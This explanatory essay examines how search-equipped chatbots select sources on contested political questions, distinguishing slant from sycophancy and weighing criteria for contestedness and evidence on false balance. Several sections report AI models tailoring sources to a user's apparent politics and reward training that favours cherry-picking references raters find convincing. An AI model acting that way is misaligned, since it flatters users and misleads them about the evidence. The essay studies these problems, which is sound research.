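# Neutral and non-sycophantic sourcing on contested political questions

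## What makes a choice of sources neutral, slanted or sycophantic?

Many AI chatbots now search the web before they answer. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads pages the search returns, writes an answer from them and links to some of them as citations. Source selection is the choice of which documents the system retrieves, cites and quotes, and how much space it gives each one. Few people care which reputable page a chatbot cites for the boiling point of ethanol, but the choice matters more on political questions, because informed people disagree about them and the documents conflict. A reader who sees ten links under an answer about immigration or taxes learns almost nothing about the pages the system left out.

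Complaints about these answers tend to confuse slant with sycophancy. Sources are slanted if they consistently lean towards one political side. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Sources are sycophantic if they are chosen to suit the user's apparent views, so that a socialist and a libertarian who ask the same question get different reading lists. A neutral selection has neither fault, and each fault needs its own test.

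### From question to cited answer

The stages are easy to see in an early system whose model had to type a command for each one. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model at OpenAI that received a question, searched Bing, opened links, scrolled, and copied passages with a "quote" command. The software stored each passage with its page title and web domain. When browsing ended, the model composed an answer from the question and the stored passages. Later systems are far more capable, but they still involve the same choices, and political slant can enter at each one.

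Sycophancy can enter before the search begins. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's prompt into one or more search queries, and it may draw on the user's location and on stored memories of earlier chats. In the page's example, a request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. The page does not mention politics, but a system that can add a user's diet to a query could also add a remark about a favourite senator.

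Next comes retrieval. A retriever is a program that ranks documents by how closely they match the query, and a query's phrasing is part of what it matches. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, built a collection of about 17,000 news articles with equal numbers from the left and the right, then ran paired queries about the same story. One query asked whether a $10.10 minimum wage was a fair way to lift nearly a million people out of poverty. Its partner asked whether the same policy would unfairly eliminate about 500,000 jobs. All six retrievers in the test returned articles that leaned towards the side of the query. The effect was small. The researchers scored each set of articles by

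lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / all articles in the set,

which runs from −1 to +1. In the top ten results, the lean of right-worded and left-worded queries differed by 0.023 to 0.045. That amounts to one left-leaning article swapped for a right-leaning one in every four to nine pairs of searches.

The system then discards most of what it retrieved. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a public website where people compare the answers of search-equipped models. They observed that models that reason step by step before answering rerank sources and drop those that look irrelevant. An outlet's name can influence which sources a model keeps. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave models three articles about the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had them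 pick one. When they swapped the outlet labels but not the articles, the models' picks shifted. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist labels, and telling them not to be biased did little to change that.

The system then chooses which of the surviving pages to cite. *The Table of Media Bias Elements (2026)*, a catalogue of bias in news writing, describes source selection bias as citing a source that is probably partial on the topic without telling the reader. Its example is a news report that cites the Russian agency TASS for the claim that the port of Mariupol, in Russian-controlled Ukraine, is working at full capacity. Such a report can be biased even if it quotes TASS accurately. An answer on the minimum wage could have the same fault if it cited an estimate from a restaurant trade group or a trade union without saying that the source is probably partial.

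Choosing what to quote leaves even more room for slant, because one impartial document can support both sides. The two minimum-wage queries above rest on the same report by the Congressional Budget Office, the agency that estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress. One answer could quote the report's figure for people leaving poverty, and another its figure for lost jobs. Both quotations would pass a fact-check. Journalists have long chosen quotations in this way. In news articles that annotators had marked for bias, *In Plain Sight* (2019) found that 48.7% of informational bias, which comes from the choice of information rather than from loaded words, was inside quotations.

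Last, an answer can be slanted in how much space it gives each side. It can link to five sources from each side but give one side four paragraphs and the other a sentence. Counting links won't reveal this imbalance. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) lists uneven word count among the recurring categories of media bias.

Small slants at successive steps can add up. Suppose a system starts with 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning documents, and retrieval, filtering and citation each keep 60% of the left-leaning documents and 50% of the right-leaning ones. About eleven left-leaning documents and six right-leaning ones would reach the answer. Slants in opposite directions can also cancel out, so auditing one step is a poor way to judge the finished answer.

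### How raters could teach a system which outlets to cite

Some of these tilts may come from training. Developers have raters, who may be people or other models, compare answers and pick the better one. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices and score new answers. Developers use these scores to train the system that answers users, or to choose among its drafts. For WebGPT, OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons. A one-point difference in score meant roughly a 73% chance that raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The best version of the system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

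The raters judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or by common knowledge, and they rated how trustworthy the references were. They did not have to research the questions themselves, which was sensible because checking a claim against a page is far easier than finding out whether it is true. But this method lets a rater's trust in an outlet influence the score. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure rewards models that "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references misrepresent the evidence.

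Suppose raters trust outlets that share their politics. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, notes that readers may trust information more when it shows signs of coming from a reputable source with a congenial worldview. If most raters lean one way, the reward model gives higher scores to that side's outlets, and every user gets more of them, which is slant. If the raters are politically mixed and each judges answers to his or her own questions, the reward model can learn to favor left-leaning outlets when the question sounds left-wing and right-leaning ones when it sounds right-wing, which is sycophancy. Recruiting a balanced set of raters would therefore not be enough to make the choice of sources neutral.

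There is evidence for parts of this mechanism. Miroyan and colleagues found that people preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285), so raters do not reliably check whether a source supports the claim. Reward models can exaggerate such habits because they rely on superficial features more than human raters do, according to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). But Miroyan and colleagues sorted the cited websites by type, such as news or social media, and not by political leaning, so it is still only a plausible inference that citing politically congenial outlets leads to higher scores.

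### Slanted compared with what?

The word "bias" comes from English lawn bowls, where makers weighted one side of the ball so that it would curve away from a straight path, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly recounts in an extract from his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly. People can see the curve only because they know where a straight roll would have gone. In Kelly's general account, bias likewise involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness", as quoted in Public Discourse's review of the book (2023).

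On this account, slant can be measured only after someone chooses a standard, and different standards can give opposite results for the same list of sources. For example, a list with seven left-leaning sources out of ten leans left by two if the standard is an even split. If the standard instead weights sources by accuracy, so that they appear in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and eight of the ten best-supported documents come from left-leaning publishers, the same list leans right by one.

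Slant is a systematic departure from the standard, in the same political direction over many questions. One lopsided answer proves little, because a program that picked each of ten sources by tossing a fair coin between left and right would still cite seven or more left-leaning ones about 17% of the time.

Kelly's account also explains why disputes about bias last so long. Two people with opposed politics may be equally informed and equally rational, and each will still see the other as biased because they judge bias by different standards. An accusation that a chatbot's sources are slanted may be accurate, or it may show only that the accuser uses a different standard. Better measurement tools don't remove this problem, because every tool has a standard built into it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, uses an automated judge that compares each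 answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer on the same topic and gives the highest reward to the midpoint. This is a workable training target, but an answer close to one of the samples loses reward even when the evidence supports it, and a more extreme sample on one side would move the midpoint.

Philosophers dispute parts of the theory. One objection is that a person who always mispronounces the same word departs systematically from a standard, yet nobody would call that bias. This objection has less force against political slant, which requires a direction as well as a pattern. A chatbot that keeps citing dead links, for example, is faulty but not slanted. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) rejects Kelly's claim that "bias" has a separate sense that implies no criticism, and Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* responds. Researchers can measure a departure without settling that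 dispute, because its size does not depend on whether anyone deserves blame for it.

### Two models, two tests

An example with invented numbers shows why slant and sycophancy need separate tests. In this example, the standard is five left-leaning and five right-leaning sources, and each figure is an average over many questions.

| | Left-leaning sources cited to a left-wing user | Left-leaning sources cited to a right-wing user | Average | Gap between users, as a share of sources |
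|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Model Y | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at averages would pass Model X and fail Model Y, even though Model X gave neither user the even selection of sources that its average suggests. It favored each user's own side, and the opposite slants cancelled out in the average. The average also depends on which users the auditor tests. If four in five are left-wing, Model X scores 6.2 and looks more slanted than Model Y.

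A tester can check for sycophancy by asking the same questions as users with different politics and seeing whether the sources stay the same. Model X fails this test because it gives one user seven left-leaning sources and another user three. People can agree that it fails without first agreeing on the right number, because whatever that number is, Model X misses it by at least two sources for at least one of these users.

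A model that passes treats all users alike, which is necessary for neutrality but not sufficient. Model Y passes but is still slanted if five is the standard, and a model that cited ten left-leaning sources to every user would also pass.

The direction of the gap matters too. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies answers about international conflicts, defines political sycophancy as a shift towards the user's stated identity, in this case nationality, while the facts and the task stay the same. It scores each pair of answers +1 for a shift towards the user, −1 for a shift away and 0 for neither, and averages the scores. A model that cited three left-leaning sources to the left-wing user and seven to the right-wing one would fail the test of constancy without being sycophantic. Different studies may also use different scales. On the scale of Tang and colleagues, which subtracts left from right,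 Model X has a gap of 0.8, not 0.4.

Leaving out the user's politics doesn't give a tester a neutral reading either. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models given a bare questionnaire tended to identify the asker as a researcher or academic who expected a left-leaning answer. The anonymous user is therefore another case to include in the comparison.

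### When sources may properly differ

It is fair to expect two users to get the same sources only if their questions mean the same thing. A tenant in Berlin and a tenant in Texas who both ask what limits a landlord's rent increases need different sources because different laws apply to them. Someone who writes in Spanish may reasonably get pages in Spanish, but the language is no reason to change the political mix of sources. Tang and colleagues themselves say that tailoring retrieval to a user is not harmful in itself, and give the example of diseases that are more common in some populations than in others.

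An explicit request for one side is another good reason to adapt sources to the user. A debater who asks for the strongest case against rent control should get a one-sided list. Researchers have a separate term for this kind of adaptation, "steerability". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that related work uses it when testing whether people can deliberately move a model towards a given perspective. For sources, what matters is whether the user asked for the perspective or the system guessed it.

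Wording makes the line hard to apply. The query about people leaving poverty and the query about lost jobs differ in politics, but they also ask about different effects of the same law, so they should not get identical sources. Some of the gap that Tang and colleagues measured may therefore be a proper response to a different question. Loaded questions raise the opposite difficulty. Someone who asks "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" needs the evidence that the landing was real at least as much as someone who asks "When did the moon landing happen?" When Nakano and colleagues tried 60 such questions on WebGPT, it tended to answer less accurately when the question assumed a false belief, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

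A cleaner design keeps the question the same and changes only what users say about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat, and the models' answers shifted, much more for the Republican. They asked the models for opinions rather than sources, but the same sentence would work before a request for citations.

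## Which political questions count as contested?

Whether a list of sources is fair depends on whether the question has one defensible answer or several. A developer who treats the cause of global warming as contested will want sources for two sides, while one who treats it as settled will want the best account of the evidence. Both could follow their own sourcing rules perfectly and still give readers very different lists. Here, a contested question is one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled, their values differ, or both.

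People who build tests for language models have to decide in advance which questions are contested. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far a model's answers shift when the user invites an opinion, and it sorts its 104 test items into six categories. Twenty are claims about what policy ought to be, on which a model may take a stance if invited. Another 24 are textbook questions, such as the rate law of a zero-order chemical reaction, where an invitation should make little difference. Fifteen look settled but are in dispute, and a good answer to those conveys how uncertain the evidence is. An item placed in the wrong category would be graded incorrectly, because the same shift is right in one category and wrong in another.

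Deciding which political questions are contested is difficult. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators labelled unstated claims in tweets about immigration and Covid-19. They kept returning to the question of what counted as controversial, and settled on content that could influence opinion, perceptions or behaviour on the two topics. That definition may work for labelling tweets, but it is far too broad for choosing sources, because an accurate count of hospital deaths can also influence opinion.

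### Criteria from the classroom

Schoolteachers face much the same decision, and philosophers of education have argued about it for half a century. They distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only at understanding (Tillson, 2017, *When to teach for belief*). The usual view is that teachers should handle settled questions directively and controversial ones non-directively, but philosophers disagree about how to decide which questions are controversial.

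Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau (2026), in *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy*, set out the main criteria for deciding whether a question is controversial. Under the behavioural criterion, which they trace to Charles Bailey in 1975, a question is controversial if people actually dispute it in public. Robert Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion in 1981, under which a matter is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it and none of those views is "contrary to reason". The political criterion applies only to moral questions, which it treats as controversial "where public values are silent", that is, where liberal-democratic values such as human rights and tolerance don't settle the answer.

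The best-known defence of the epistemic criterion is Michael Hand's 2008 article "What Should We Teach as Controversial?". He starts from the premise that education should above all make people think and act rationally. He argues that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, students will learn that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies a belief. In earlier work, he argued that when the evidence is not decisive, a teacher can usually get students to believe something only by non-rational means, which is indoctrination.

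The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy added a "politically authentic" criterion. In *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, they describe political issues as controversial when those issues have traction on ballots, in courts, in party platforms, in legislatures or in political movements. This is a narrower version of the behavioural criterion, since it counts a dispute raised by a party with seats in parliament but not one raised only on a fringe website.

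### Taking a carbon tax apart

Most political questions have parts of different kinds, so calling the whole question contested or settled will usually be wrong for some parts. In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, Hess separated empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions about what we should do. Whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, and what to do about it is an open policy question. But some policy questions are settled, such as whether women should have the vote, and many empirical questions are open.

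The question "Should the country adopt a carbon tax?" contains at least these parts:

| Claim | Kind | Sources it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels warms the climate | Fact, settled | A scientific assessment that reviews the whole literature |
| Carbon taxes elsewhere have cut emissions substantially | Fact, but researchers may dispute the size | Several evaluations of real taxes, including any that found small effects |
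| A tax of $50 a ton would cut national emissions by a fifth in ten years | Forecast | Projections from several modelling groups, with their assumptions |
| People today should pay more for fuel for the sake of people not yet born | Value judgment | Writers who accept the claim and writers who reject it, in their own words |

Forecasts are easy to mistake for facts because they come with numbers. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast until the ten years have passed, so a reader needs to know who made it, how their earlier forecasts turned out and what they assumed. Two competent groups may disagree about the effects of a tax only because one assumes that the government will return the revenue to households.

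Returning the money also raises closely linked questions of fact and value. One proposal that Enzmann and colleagues used in their research would refund all the revenue from a carbon price in equal payments per person. Suppose the price is $50 a ton, the average person is responsible for ten tons a year, and nobody changes their habits. Everyone gets $500 back. Someone responsible for six tons pays $300 and ends up $200 ahead, while someone responsible for 16 tons pays $800 and ends up $300 behind. Data on household emissions can show who would lose money, but not whether it is fair for the losers to include a rural commuter with no bus service.

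For value judgments, a source can at least establish who holds the view. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a safety proposal for AI systems that make predictions, relies on the point that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false, even for philosophers who deny that moral claims can be either. An answer can therefore cite a party's manifesto as evidence that the party thinks a tax is unfair, and readers can check the citation. Attribution can't replace evidence on factual questions, because "A senator said the planet is not warming" may be accurate and still leave the reader misinformed.

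Official guidance for schools in England separates the parts in a similar way. The Department for Education's *Political impartiality guidance for schools* (2022) says teachers need not present unsubstantiated denials of human-caused climate change to provide balance. But possible solutions "should be taught in a balanced manner", as quoted in Schools Week's *Political impartiality guidance*. A single document can mix the two, though. In the 2007 Dimmock case, Tes reports, a court ruled that using Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in teaching on climate change was "political". A chatbot that cites a campaigning film or article for a settled fact also passes on the campaign's message, which it would avoid by citing a plain scientific assessment.

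### Where each criterion breaks down

Critics usually complain that the behavioural criterion counts too many questions as contested, since some people dispute even the shape of the Earth. A worse problem is that people can create disagreement on purpose. An industry can make a question controversial without any new findings by paying a few doubters and getting them into the newspapers. Balanced sourcing then becomes false balance, the equal treatment of positions with very unequal evidence.

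Hess and McAvoy's version makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. In *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, a teacher's discussion of their book, Jordan (2021) points out that one American party has resisted climate scientists' conclusions. He writes that an issue is politically open, however conclusive the evidence, as long as enough people disagree to carry an election. Hess and McAvoy propose relying on "actual experts" for empirical questions, and they concede that teachers must also use judgment. So in practice they apply something close to the epistemic criterion to facts and keep political authenticity for policy.

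People under pressure may still fall back on the behavioural criterion. Enzmann and colleagues asked 23 German teacher educators, in five groups, to sort ten texts on climate change into those that deserved equal treatment in class and those that teachers could exclude. Participants' reasons referred most often to public disagreement (66 coded passages), followed by the state of expert opinion (59), while whether a view was rationally defensible came up in 23. The sample is small, and the counts don't measure how much weight each reason carried. One participant worried that teachers who left out a publicly held view could face accusations of indoctrination. An AI developer facing accusations of political bias has a similar motive to call a question contested.

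The trouble with the epistemic criterion is that someone has to judge what is reasonable. Hand's own application shows how much can depend on that judgment. In a 2007 paper he examined three arguments that homosexual acts are morally wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that teachers should encourage the belief that such acts are acceptable. David Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a study guide to the paper, calls this a bold move and suggests two ways to resist it: reject the criterion, or find a defensible argument that Hand missed. Many religious conservatives think they have such an argument, so for them the criterion only turns the moral dispute into a dispute over who counts as reasonable.

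Trevor Cooling, who writes on religious education, criticized the criterion for "over-reliance on the decisiveness of reason" and for neglecting fairness. He would treat an issue as controversial if communities of belief differ over it, as long as those communities value giving reasons and want to live together peacefully. Hand answered him in *Religion, reason and non-directive teaching* (2014), and Cooling replied in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) that Hand had misunderstood his aim. Some liberal philosophers would restrict the criterion to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023) that this restriction either has absurd consequences or forces its defenders to undermine their own position.

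Other critics doubt that the choice is between endorsement and neutrality. Warnick and Smith deny that withholding a known answer teaches students to distrust reason, since maths teachers withhold answers whenever they set a problem. They recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses the most reasonable position, gives the reasons and asks students to consider why it might be wrong. Hand replies that there is no third option, because a teacher either intends to persuade or doesn't. Tillson finds this unhelpful, because two teachers could then behave identically and only one would be at fault. Source selection partly avoids that problem, since anyone can inspect the links in an answer, whatever its designers intended. Soft-directive sourcing would also be easy, because an answer could link first to the best evidence for the best-supported view and then to that view's strongest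 critics.

Tillson rejects both of Hand's arguments but keeps the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, those on which being misinformed is harmful. His example is a smoker who learns only after a lung cancer diagnosis that smoking probably caused it. His doctor explains that nobody told him because he never asked. Tillson also wants expert consensus before teachers promote a belief, because most teachers only pass on what others have found out. This requirement seems even more apt for a chatbot that summarises search results. Someone still has to make the judgment, but it rests on expert consensus, which outsiders can check, rather than on one person's view of the evidence.

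The political criterion looks easier to apply because countries write down many of their public values, but those values differ between countries. Germany's constitution abolishes the death penalty, while the US Constitution leaves room for it and the states disagree. On a strict reading, a user in Munich who asks whether the state should execute murderers would get sources for one answer, and a user in Houston would get sources for two, although the moral arguments are the same in both cities. Hand objects to the criterion because he thinks the line between public and private matters properly limits what the state may force on people, but not what a school may encourage. The state shouldn't dictate anyone's diet, for example, but schools still teach that healthy eating is good. The criterion also doesn't apply to factual questions, so it could classify only part of the carbon tax question.

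For factual claims and forecasts, then, the epistemic criterion has the strongest case, and expert agreement is the main evidence that a claim is settled. Value judgments are harder. Political authenticity is probably the most practical test for them, since anyone can look up a ballot measure or a bill, but it needs a limit based on basic rights, and people will disagree about where that limit falls.

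### When a question changes status

Hess describes questions that are moving between open and settled as "in the tip", and she titled a chapter of her 2009 book "Teaching in the Tip". Same-sex marriage was moving towards settled in the United States when she and McAvoy published *The Political Classroom* in 2015. Questions can also move from settled to open, and in her Kappan interview Hess remarked on how much debate there now was over questions that had seemed settled.

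A question's status can change at different times under different criteria. A court ruling or a new law may settle a question politically overnight without making the arguments on either side any better or worse. Some of the German teacher educators thought the European Union's ban on single-use plastics was a suitable topic for debate because legislators had argued over it. Others thought the debate was over because the ban had passed.

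On factual questions, experts may be slow to agree or may be wrong. Tillson suggests that Darwin's theory already amounted to knowledge while his colleagues were still divided over it, so a test of expert consensus would have classed evolution as contested for years after Darwin had good grounds for it. Geologists made a bigger mistake about continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. Most of them rejected it until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s.

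Officials can also overstate what experts know. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne, but later accepted that the virus does spread through the air. Jordan cites an article in *The Atlantic* by David Zweig, who showed that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had relied on a flawed study for its advice on masks in schools. Jordan guesses that liberals will dismiss the episode as an anomaly, while people on the other side will take it as proof that experts can't be trusted.

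These cases raise the question of who gets to declare a consensus, though they don't justify treating every consensus as one opinion among many. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy*, a review of a book by Jonathan Zimmerman and Emily Robertson, describes their distinction between topics that divide only the public, such as evolution, and topics that also divide experts. Applying this distinction requires evidence of whether experts disagree. Surveys of specialists, research reviews and separate assessments from several countries are all better evidence than one agency's announcement.

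Official advice is especially weak evidence of consensus, because it often includes a value judgment. Whether children should wear masks at school depends on how many infections the masks prevent, which epidemiologists can study. It also depends on how much discomfort and lost learning is worth accepting to prevent those infections, and epidemiologists have no special authority on that. A chatbot that cites their advice as settling the whole question is claiming more than their expertise supports. When a chatbot calls a question settled, it should also give the date of the evidence, because experts may have changed their minds since its training ended.

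## Should sources be split evenly between the sides?

The simplest standard for an open question is an even split, which gives each side the same number of sources or the same space. Journalists have long followed a version of it. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes the media scholar Robert Entman, who described balance as giving the "legitimate spokespersons" of each side in a significant dispute "roughly equal attention".

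An even split is easy to check. A reader who distrusts a chatbot's developer can count the links for and against rent control without knowing which side is right, and the developer doesn't have to know either. Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who studied science reporting, called balance "a surrogate for validity checks", because the typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to test a claim. That reason is weaker for a chatbot, which can read fifty papers before it answers.

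A better reason for an even split is that it limits the influence of the selector's own politics. Selectors who pick sources by quality may sincerely find that most of the good ones lean their own way, whether left or right. An even split stops them from giving their side more sources, but they can still pick the other side's weakest advocate, and a reader who only counts sources won't notice.

### Even by what measure?

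"Balanced" can mean several things, and they conflict. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a wealth tax with ten sources, seven for the tax and three against, and gives supporters 600 of the answer's 1,000 words. A simple measure of how far this is from a target is

distance = ½ × the sum, over all positions, of |actual share − target share|.

It runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap at all. For counts, it equals the fraction of sources you would have to replace to match the target. Against a 50:50 target, the seven-to-three list scores ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so you would have to replace two of the ten sources with sources from the smaller side. The other targets below use invented figures for polls, parliamentary seats and published articles.

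| Target | What it measures | Target shares (for : against) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | How many documents each side gets | 50 : 50 | 0.2 |
| Equal space | How much of the answer each side gets | 50 : 50 | 0.1 |
| Public opinion | What people currently think | 60 : 40 | 0.1 |
| Seats in the legislature | How strong each side's parties are | 40 : 60 | 0.3 |
| Published material | What people have written on the question | 70 : 30 | 0 |

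The same answer can be perfectly balanced by one measure and badly unbalanced by another. In *Political balance in the news*, a review of research on news coverage, Hopmann, Van Aelst and Legnante (2012) found that even after researchers measure coverage, it is hard to say what balanced coverage would have been. They distinguish balance based on political rules from balance based on journalists' own norms, and conclude that Western broadcasters mostly follow their own norms unless forced to do otherwise.

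Each target also has its own distortions. Equal space favours familiar ideas because, as Boykoff and Boykoff point out, new and complicated ideas take longer to explain. Polls change from month to month and partly reflect what people have already read. Seats depend on the electoral system. In the 2024 British election, Labour won about 34% of the vote and 63% of the seats. Published material reflects who has the time and money to write, and search engines tend to reproduce that mix unless somebody corrects it.

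The distance doesn't show which side was overrepresented, so an auditor has to report that separately. It is also never negative, so random variation raises its average even without any slant. Picking ten sources by coin toss gives an average distance of about 0.12 from an even split. An auditor should therefore pool the sources from many questions before calculating the distance.

### What false balance does to readers

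The best-known evidence against an even split comes from a study of American newspapers. Boykoff and Boykoff took a random sample of 636 news stories on global warming, published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading papers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They compared the stories with the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause of warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35.29% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, and the researchers judged these closest to the science. They objected to giving the two views equal weight, but did not consider a story biased just because it mentioned the sceptics.

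In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasized the human contribution to climate change. Balanced stories dominated from 1990, as a small group of sceptical spokespeople became prominent. An industry plan leaked in 1998 proposed recruiting and training sympathetic scientists, with a media budget of $600,000. Its planners would have measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If sources are split evenly, a campaign like this can get half the coverage just by being recognized as a side.

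The study's other headline figure is much weaker evidence. Of 367 stories about what to do, 78.20% gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias because scientists broadly agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain (2008), a blog that accepts there was a false balance problem, objects that Boykoff and Boykoff conflated scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection seems right, since deciding what to do is partly a value judgment.

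Newspaper counts can't show what readers came to believe, either, and testing how coverage affects readers takes experiments. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites surveys in which the American public strongly accepted the consensus on greenhouse gases despite years of balanced coverage.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated material. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. This belief about experts statistically accounted for the loss of certainty. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a similar experiment with 320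 undergraduates, found that the balanced article also made readers less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children.

These readers had little other information. Someone who sees one expert on each side, without being told how many experts hold each view, can reasonably guess that the field is split. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether also giving those numbers is enough to correct that impression.

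In one experiment, 393 Americans saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The panel largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two, such as whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

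On the high-consensus statements, people who read the paired comments perceived less agreement among the economists, even though the same screen showed the exact percentages. They were also less inclined to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments made little difference. Support for using the experts' view to guide policy also depended on the order of the comments, averaging 3.25 on a five-point scale when the agreeing comment came first and 2.87 when it came second. A chatbot could therefore split its sources evenly and still favor whichever side it cites first.

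Koehler found the same kind of distortion with film reviews. Participants who read excerpts from the best and the worst review of each film were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, even when they also saw a full count of good and bad reviews. The gaps were modest in two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger (0.59) in a third, where participants had to rate every excerpt and so couldn't skip any. People may not allow enough for how the excerpts were chosen, or seeing two camps may incline them to assume that opinion is evenly split. Koehler suggests testing the second explanation by showing comments in proportion to how common each view is among experts. If it is correct, nine sources on one side and one on the other would mislead people less than one of each.

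The wider evidence is mixed. Koehler cites a 2004 experiment in which a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect, while a mention of studies with contrary results did. In a 2012 experiment, conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another. Later work on climate change fits his findings better. Northwestern University (2022) reported research in which false balance could lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. It also reported that people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement of the broader expert consensus. Together, the experiments suggest that stating the consensus helps but may not undo the effect of pairing the two sides equally.

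A newer experiment shows that exaggerating doubt can do harm even without a pair of opposing sources. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism to say that a link could not be ruled out. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) calls that claim false. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a test of the old and new wording on nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read the new version rated vaccines as riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated, and trusted the CDC less. A chatbot that set the new CDC page against a medical review would create a false balance between two sources that both look authoritative.

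### The BBC's long attempt to do better

British broadcasters have worked for years under a rule of "due impartiality". *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, defines "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". It explicitly says that broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include an opposing view in every news story. If one side declines an interview, a broadcaster can summarize that side's position, say on air that the side was invited, or have the presenter challenge the guest. Most of these rules also apply to the BBC, and Ofcom has proposed adapting them to individual items on the BBC's website, which are more like a chatbot's answer than a television debate is.

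In 2011 the BBC's governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review of the broadcaster's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He praised the coverage overall, according to Chemistry World's *The BBC Trust's review of the corporation's science reporting*, but found that an "over-rigid" reading of the impartiality guidelines sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". His examples included the safety of the MMR vaccine and of genetically modified crops. He wanted the BBC to tell audiences where the weight of scientific opinion lay and still leave room for real scientific disagreement.

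Imperial College London's *BBC science coverage* (2011), an analysis for the same review, found a different fault. Only one in eight broadcast news items about research included a scientist unconnected with the work. When there was a second voice, it tended to be someone who objected to the whole field. Some television reports on genetically modified monkeys had comments from anti-vivisectionists but none from scientists who could discuss the limits of the study. Those reports would have passed a count of voices for and against, even though nobody in them checked the science.

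The BBC appointed a science editor, set up a forum to oversee science coverage and trained its editors. When the current-affairs programme *Newsnight* covered research on primates soon after the review, its science editor suggested a discussion between two scientific perspectives instead of the usual "pro" and "anti" guests. But the BBC still sometimes used the old format. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012) found a newspaper blogger and an environmental campaigner debating on air whether global temperatures had stopped rising. In another case, *Newsnight* apparently booked two politicians to discuss climate policy, and they ended up arguing about the science.

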